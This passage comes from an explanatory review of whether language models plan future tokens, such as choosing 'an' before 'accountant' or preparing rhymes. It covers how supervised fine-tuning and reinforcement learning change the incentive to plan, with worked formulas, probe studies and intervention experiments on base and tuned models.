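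The effects are much smaller than on star graphs, and multi-token prediction lowered both mathematics scores. In 3-billion-parameter models, future summaries raised the GSM8K score by 2.6 percentage points but changed most other scores little. The method also roughly doubles the compute needed for training, because it requires a second model of the same size, and the researchers didn't compare it with ordinary training using equal compute.

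These tests also measure more than looking ahead. A model might answer more science questions correctly because the extra predictions help it learn more from the same text, even if it plans its sentences no differently. Researchers could test whether ordinary training leaves planning underdeveloped by comparing such models with ordinarily trained ones on articles or rhymes, using the same interventions as in the earlier experiments.

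Adding lookahead to existing language models has been less successful. Noci and colleagues fine-tuned Olmo 2 (1 billion parameters) and Qwen 2.5 (half a billion) to use latent lookahead on math and logic problems. The results were mixed. Overall, the fine-tuned models only matched ordinary autoregressive models, and they seemed to have trouble learning to look ahead.

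## How fine-tuning changes the incentive

Most people who use a language model use one that its developers trained further after next-token training. This extra training, called fine-tuning, can keep the incentives the base model had or add a new one, depending on whether the model learns from existing text or from scores on text it writes itself.

### Existing text and the model's own text

Supervised fine-tuning keeps the next-token loss and teacher forcing, and changes only the training text. The model might train on questions paired with good answers instead of a broad sample of the web. If one answer reads "Someone who handles financial records is an accountant", the model incurs a loss for giving "an" a low probability, but the training is still consequence-blind because the next word is "accountant" whatever the model predicted.

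In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own completion, and a scorer gives the whole completion a number, called the reward. The scorer may be a program that checks the answer to a math problem. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the scorer is usually a second model that predicts which answers people would prefer. The training is on-policy if the model keeps writing new completions as it learns.

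A simple version of the method moves the model's weights in the direction

Σ_t (R − b) ∇ log P(y_t | s_t)

where y_t is the token the model wrote at position t, s_t is the text before it, R is the reward for the whole completion and b is the average reward for that prompt. Supervised fine-tuning follows the same formula with R − b set to 1 and the tokens taken from existing text.

Suppose a model writes ten completions of "Someone who handles financial records is". One continues with "an accountant" and gets a reward of 1, while the other nine begin with "a" and get 0. The average reward, b, is 0.1, so R − b is 0.9 for every token in the good completion and −0.1 for every token in the others. Training makes "an" more likely even if the scorer checks only for the word "accountant", because the model wrote "accountant" after it.

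Jelassi, Kwun and colleagues (2026) argue in *Energy-Based Fine-Tuning* that teacher forcing never teaches a model to handle errors that compound as it writes. Reinforcement learning does train on the model's own text, but it provides only one number per completion and makes the model's probabilities less reliable. Their alternative trains the model to write completions whose overall statistics match those of real ones. In their experiments, models trained this way were as accurate as those trained by reinforcement learning with automatically checked answers, and they predicted text better. A model can therefore learn from the consequences of its own tokens without an explicit reward.

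Supervised fine-tuning can have a similar effect if developers have a model write many answers, keep the best and train on those with the ordinary next-token loss. The loss still doesn't account for how each word affects the rest of the answer, but the selection does. Suppose 10% of the answers begin with "an" and 90% with "a", and graders keep half of the first group and a tenth of the second. "An" then begins 36% of the remaining answers, and the model learns to write it more often.

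### An early test for steering

The 2022 post that prompted the dispute over articles argued that training on whole completions creates an incentive to look past the next token. The feedback on an early token depends on later tokens, which the model generated with that early token in its input. A model that anticipated those later tokens could write higher-scoring completions.

The post reported a test on InstructGPT, a series of tuned versions of GPT-3. Each prompt told the model to choose between two options with equal probability. Option A might be a string of insults and false claims, and option B a friendly greeting. The letters are harmless, so a model that avoided "A" might be anticipating the text it would have to write next. Across more than 1,000 prompts that varied the order of the options, three of the four InstructGPT models noticeably favoured the inoffensive option's letter.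 The post compared these results with those from base GPT-3 models and from control prompts, on which the tuned models split their choices almost evenly.

The researchers later realised that this wasn't good evidence of looking ahead. Both options were already in the prompt, so a model could have learned to avoid a letter that stood next to offensive text, without considering what would follow it. Another problem, which a commenter pointed out, is that a base model should also avoid "A" if the prompt describes an assistant that never says anything offensive, because "A" is unlikely to come next in such a conversation. The prompts were also less varied than their number suggests, since they combined about 32 sets of options with about 25 templates.

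It also didn't test reinforcement learning, because OpenAI had made most of these models by supervised fine-tuning on human-written examples and on model-written answers that graders had given the top score. Training on top-scored answers could still have taught the models to prefer tokens that led to good answers.

The post described a better test that was still in progress. Some prompts would need only a letter as the answer, while others would imply that the model had to repeat the whole option. If a model avoided "A" more strongly when it would have to write out the insults, the letter's position next to them couldn't fully explain the avoidance.

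### The best policy under a reward

A model trained only to maximise a reward may start writing strange text that happens to score well. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026) explains that developers therefore start from the base model and keep the new model close to it, usually by subtracting a penalty from the reward. The penalty is a weight, β, times the KL divergence, which measures how far the new model's probabilities are from the base model's.

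The best policy is the set of probabilities that maximises the average reward minus this penalty. Blondel and colleagues give the solution for a whole completion y after a prompt x. They set β to 1, and with a general β it is

P\*(y | x) ∝ P_base(y | x) × exp(R(x, y) / β)

Adding this up over every way the text could continue after a token a gives the best probability for that token:

P\*(a | s) ∝ P_base(a | s) × exp(V(s followed by a) / β)

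V(s followed by a) = β log E[exp(R / β)]

Here E is the average over the base model's continuations after a, and V is the token's future value. If all those continuations earn the same reward, V equals that reward.

Suppose the base model gives "an" a probability of 0.1 and "a" 0.9. Every continuation after "an" earns 1, every continuation after "a" earns 0, and β is 0.5. The exponential is e², or about 7.39, for "an" and 1 for "a", so

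P\*(an) = (0.1 × 7.39) / (0.1 × 7.39 + 0.9 × 1) ≈ 0.45

The probability of "an" would rise only to 0.23 with a heavier penalty weight of 1, but to 0.86 with a lighter weight of 0.25. At a weight of 0.5, "a" keeps more than half the probability even though it is never rewarded, because moving the model further from its base would add more penalty than reward.

V usually differs from the plain average reward. Suppose that after "an" the base model writes "accountant" half the time, for a reward of 1, and "employee" the other half, for a reward of 0. V after "an" is then 0.72, which gives "an" a probability of 0.32. Using the average reward of 0.5 in the formula instead would give 0.23. V is higher than the average because the best policy also raises the probability of "accountant" after "an" from 0.5 to 0.88. The probability of the article therefore depends on which noun the tuned model will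 write after it.

Blondel and colleagues show that their equation for an ideal next-token predictor is a version of the soft Bellman equation, which reinforcement learning uses to work backwards from the end of a task. In next-token training, V reflects how common the possible continuations are in the training text, and in fine-tuning with a reward it also reflects how well they score. A base model that has learned to anticipate likely continuations may therefore already have much of what it needs to estimate which ones will score well.

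Blondel and colleagues also prove that if completions have at most T tokens and each of these token scores is within ε of its ideal value, the KL divergence between the resulting policy and the best one is at most 2Tε. For 100 tokens and an error of 0.01, this limit is 2 nats. The limit grows with length, so small errors in estimating what will follow could add up over a long answer.

As with next-token training, the formula determines the best probabilities but not how a model computes them. A fine-tuned model could learn that "an" leads to higher reward after certain descriptions without representing "accountant" until it has to write the word.

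Reinforcement learning might make it less important to anticipate a particular noun. Next-token training penalises a model that assigns low probability to the "an" in the training text. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answer, so after writing "a" it can continue with "bookkeeper", which may score just as well. The incentive to plan should be stronger where few endings are acceptable, as in a rhyming couplet.

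Training also rewards only what the model writes. If the base model gave "an" a probability of 0.001, the word would come up about once in 1,000 attempts. With the same rewards as in the first example and a penalty weight of 0.5, even the best policy would raise that probability only to 0.007. It is therefore hard to teach a behaviour this way if the base model almost never produces it.

### Recurring phrases in tuned models

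Training on a reward should make a model's text more predictable, because it shifts probability towards the continuations that score well. Li, Shi and colleagues (2024) found this in *Predicting vs. Acting* when they compared base and RLHF versions of two open model families, Llama 2 and OLMo.

The researchers sampled 100 answers to each of 80 short prompts, adjusting the randomness so that the base and tuned models used a similar variety of phrases overall. On average, the most common ten-token phrase still appeared in 60% of a tuned model's answers to a prompt, almost twice the figure for the base model. When the prompt asked for the main differences between Python and JavaScript, the tuned model's answers shared several long phrases, word for word and in the same order, with varying text in between. The base models' answers had no such structure.

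Li and colleagues call these phrases anchor spans and think they act as an implicit blueprint. They argue that planning is hard for a model whose later choices are very random, because it can't predict where an early choice will lead. Fine-tuning may therefore teach the model to choose words that lead to phrases it can reliably continue from.

The tuned models were more confident in their own text. On average, they gave their top choice for the next token a probability of nearly 0.9, compared with well below 0.7 for the base models. But they predicted other text worse than the base models did, even conversations with chat assistants. Training both versions further on the same kind of text didn't close the gap.

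Li and colleagues also trained linear probes on a late layer of the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 to predict the tokens one, two and three places beyond the next. The probes were more accurate for the tuned model than for the base model when each model was tested on text it had written. This is weak evidence of planning because, as they acknowledge, the tuned model's text is easier to predict. The probes also did better when the base model read the tuned model's text than when the tuned model read the base model's text. The tuned model therefore seems to write a narrower range of what the base model could already write.

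A model can repeat phrases without representing them in advance. In the earlier example, the reward raised the probability of "accountant" after "an" from 0.5 to 0.88. Many such changes, each affecting one choice, would be enough to make a model repeat itself. Some of the base models' variety may also come from uncertainty about what kind of text they are writing, since a bare question could be the start of an exam, a forum thread or an article. To find out whether anchor spans are plans, researchers would have to suppress a span's representation early in an answer and check whether the text leading up to the span changed. Li and colleagues didn't do any interventions.

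Other probe results have the same limits. Yan and colleagues tested only tuned models. Dong and colleagues tested both tuned and untuned models, but answer length may have been easier to predict in the tuned ones just because it follows more regular patterns.

### Plans in Gemma 2 2B's code

Nainani and colleagues made a more direct comparison by looking for plans inside the base and tuned versions of Google's Gemma 2 2B. To apply their definition of planning to many prompts, they wrote a partly automated procedure:

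1. Find a small set of features that accounts for at least 60% of the model's prediction of the next token. This typically leaves 20,000 to 30,000 features, counted separately at each layer and position.
2. Keep the features that directly promote a token the model will write later. Group those that promote the same token from the same layer and position.
3. Suppress each group and let the model continue. Count the group as a possible plan if the later token disappears and the tokens leading up to it change too.
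4. Work backwards to find the earliest position where suppression still removes the later token.
5. Test the remaining features just before the later token appears, to pick out cases of improvisation.

The researchers used a standard collection of short Python exercises and took the first 60 that the tuned version solved. The procedure classified 13 as planning and 11 as improvisation, and was inconclusive for the other 36.

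One exercise was to sort a list of pairs by their second entry. Python counts from zero, so the correct program refers to the second entry as 1. Features promoting "1" were already active eight tokens before the 1, when the model was about to write the comma that introduces the sorting rule. When the researchers suppressed these features, the model closed the bracket instead of writing the comma, and never wrote the 1.

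The base version solved all 11 improvisation exercises but only 7 of the 13 planning ones. If its six failures had fallen randomly among the 24 exercises, the chance that all six would be planning exercises is about 1.3%. But the planning exercises may simply have been harder. The tuned version's perfect score isn't informative, because the researchers had chosen exercises it could solve.

They then looked for plans in the base version and found them in many cases, including some where it failed. In one failed case, the program had to compute a tetrahedral number, the number of balls in a triangular pyramid. The correct formula is n(n + 1)(n + 2)/6, and both versions had features for the 2 before they wrote the formula's opening bracket. The base version also had features for a minus sign and wrote a wrong formula. When the researchers suppressed those features, it wrote the correct one.

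In another exercise, the program had to arrange digits into the largest possible number. The tuned version planned to sort the digits, while the base version planned to write "max" and never sorted them. Suppressing the tuned version's plan to sort made it give the same wrong answer as the base version.

Nainani and colleagues conclude that tuning refines planning but doesn't create it, perhaps by helping a model choose the right plan. The minus-sign case supports this well, because suppressing the minus-sign features was enough to make the base version produce the right formula. But they describe only a few such failures in detail. They also studied both versions using features learned from the base version, which could make plans in the tuned version harder to find. And the comparison treats tuning as a single step, so it can't separate the effect of reinforcement learning from that of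 new training text.

They tested rhyming only on the tuned version. After the line about the man who saw a carrot, it wrote "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit." The procedure found no plan at any token before "habit". The model produced that word by combining features for sounds with features for compulsion, which had responded to phrases like "had to grab". Features promoting "habit" mattered only at the last step. So tuning doesn't guarantee a plan for the rhyme, although one short line from a small model can't show what tuning does in general.

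Maar and colleagues compared base and tuned versions of every model in their rhyme experiments except Qwen3 32B, whose base version wasn't public. The tuned versions rhymed better, but the base versions also wrote second lines that led up to their rhymes. Next-token training had therefore already taught these models to prepare at least the last few words of the line.

### Articles and verbs before and after tuning

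If fine-tuning strengthened planning in general, tuned models should be better at choosing both "an" and "is". Hanna and Ameisen tested this by giving their English prompts to base Qwen-3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters.

The base models were slightly better at choosing articles. Both versions did about equally well on "a", but from 1.7 billion parameters upwards the base models had consistently higher recall for "an". The tuned models were much better at choosing verbs. Both versions got "are" right, but only the tuned ones reached high recall for "is". The base models could do the subtraction, because they gave the right number even after the researchers supplied the wrong verb, but they didn't use the result to choose the verb.

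Hanna and Ameisen attribute the difference to the training text. The article prompts resemble ordinary prose, which base models have seen in huge amounts, while the verb prompts involve arithmetic, a focus of fine-tuning. Li and colleagues found that their tuned models were worse at predicting ordinary text, which is consistent with the first part of this explanation.

The verb result shows that tuned models can be better at using a coming word to choose an earlier one, but not which part of the tuning helped. Supervised fine-tuning on worked arithmetic would reward a model for predicting "is" before "1", and reinforcement learning might reward it for writing a grammatical answer. Hanna and Ameisen also compared only the models' answers, so it is unclear whether the base models lacked features for the number or failed to connect them to the verb.

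### Reinforcement learning by itself

Hanna and Ameisen suggest that on-policy reinforcement learning strengthens the pressure to plan, but they didn't test this. Recent work on reinforcement learning mostly measures which answers a model writes, and those answers are only indirect evidence about its plans.

The formula for the best policy changes a token's probability only when some of the available tokens lead to better completions than others, so most tokens in an answer should stay much the same. Some of this work fits that prediction. *On Predictability of Reinforcement Learning Dynamics for Large Language Models* (2025) found that reinforcement learning preserved far more of the base model's top token choices than supervised fine-tuning or distillation (training a model to imitate another model's output) did. The researchers also had the base model continue solutions whose first few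 tokens came from a model with the main part of the weight changes from reinforcement learning. The base model's reasoning then came closer to that of the fully trained model. Much of the benefit may therefore come from choosing better openings, which the base model could already continue.

Reinforcement learning should reward this kind of choice, but the choice isn't evidence that the model represents the rest of the solution when it writes the opening. The model may have learned only that solutions starting in a certain way tend to succeed.

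Reinforcement learning can also teach a model to write down more of its reasoning. In *How Reinforcement Learning After Next-Token Prediction Facilitates Learning* (2025), models first learned from examples that included some long, worked-out answers. During reinforcement learning, their answers became longer and more accurate, and one model eventually produced consistently correct answers that resembled the long examples. A model that writes out its steps needs to plan less of the answer in its hidden states, so reinforcement learning could improve a model's answers while reducing its hidden planning.

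Researchers disagree about whether reinforcement learning teaches new strategies. *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training* (2026) describes studies on both sides. Some find that reinforcement learning makes a model more likely to solve a problem in a few attempts, but doesn't help it solve problems it couldn't already solve in many. Others find that long training produces solutions the base model never reached, even with extensive sampling. In ordinary models, a strategy that seems new may already have been in the training data, so the paper's experiments used a transformer trained from scratch on simple chains of rewriting steps, then taught a task with a goal through reinforcement learning. Because the researchers controlled all the training text, they could classify every solution by the strategy it used. The same design would suit a study of planning, but that study would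 also need interventions on hidden states.

There is therefore little direct evidence that reinforcement learning increases hidden planning. None of these experiments used interventions to measure a model's plans both before and after reinforcement learning alone. Xu and colleagues did probe a model they had trained with reinforcement learning, but without the same measurement from before that training, their result doesn't show whether the training increased or reduced the model's foresight.

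A better experiment would start with two copies of one base model. Researchers would train the first with reinforcement learning on a task such as rhyming, and the second with ordinary next-token training on completions written by the first. Both would learn from similar text, but only the first would be rewarded for its own choices. If suppressing the planned rhyme early in a line changed more of the words leading up to the rhyme in the first copy than in the second, the reward would be the likely cause.
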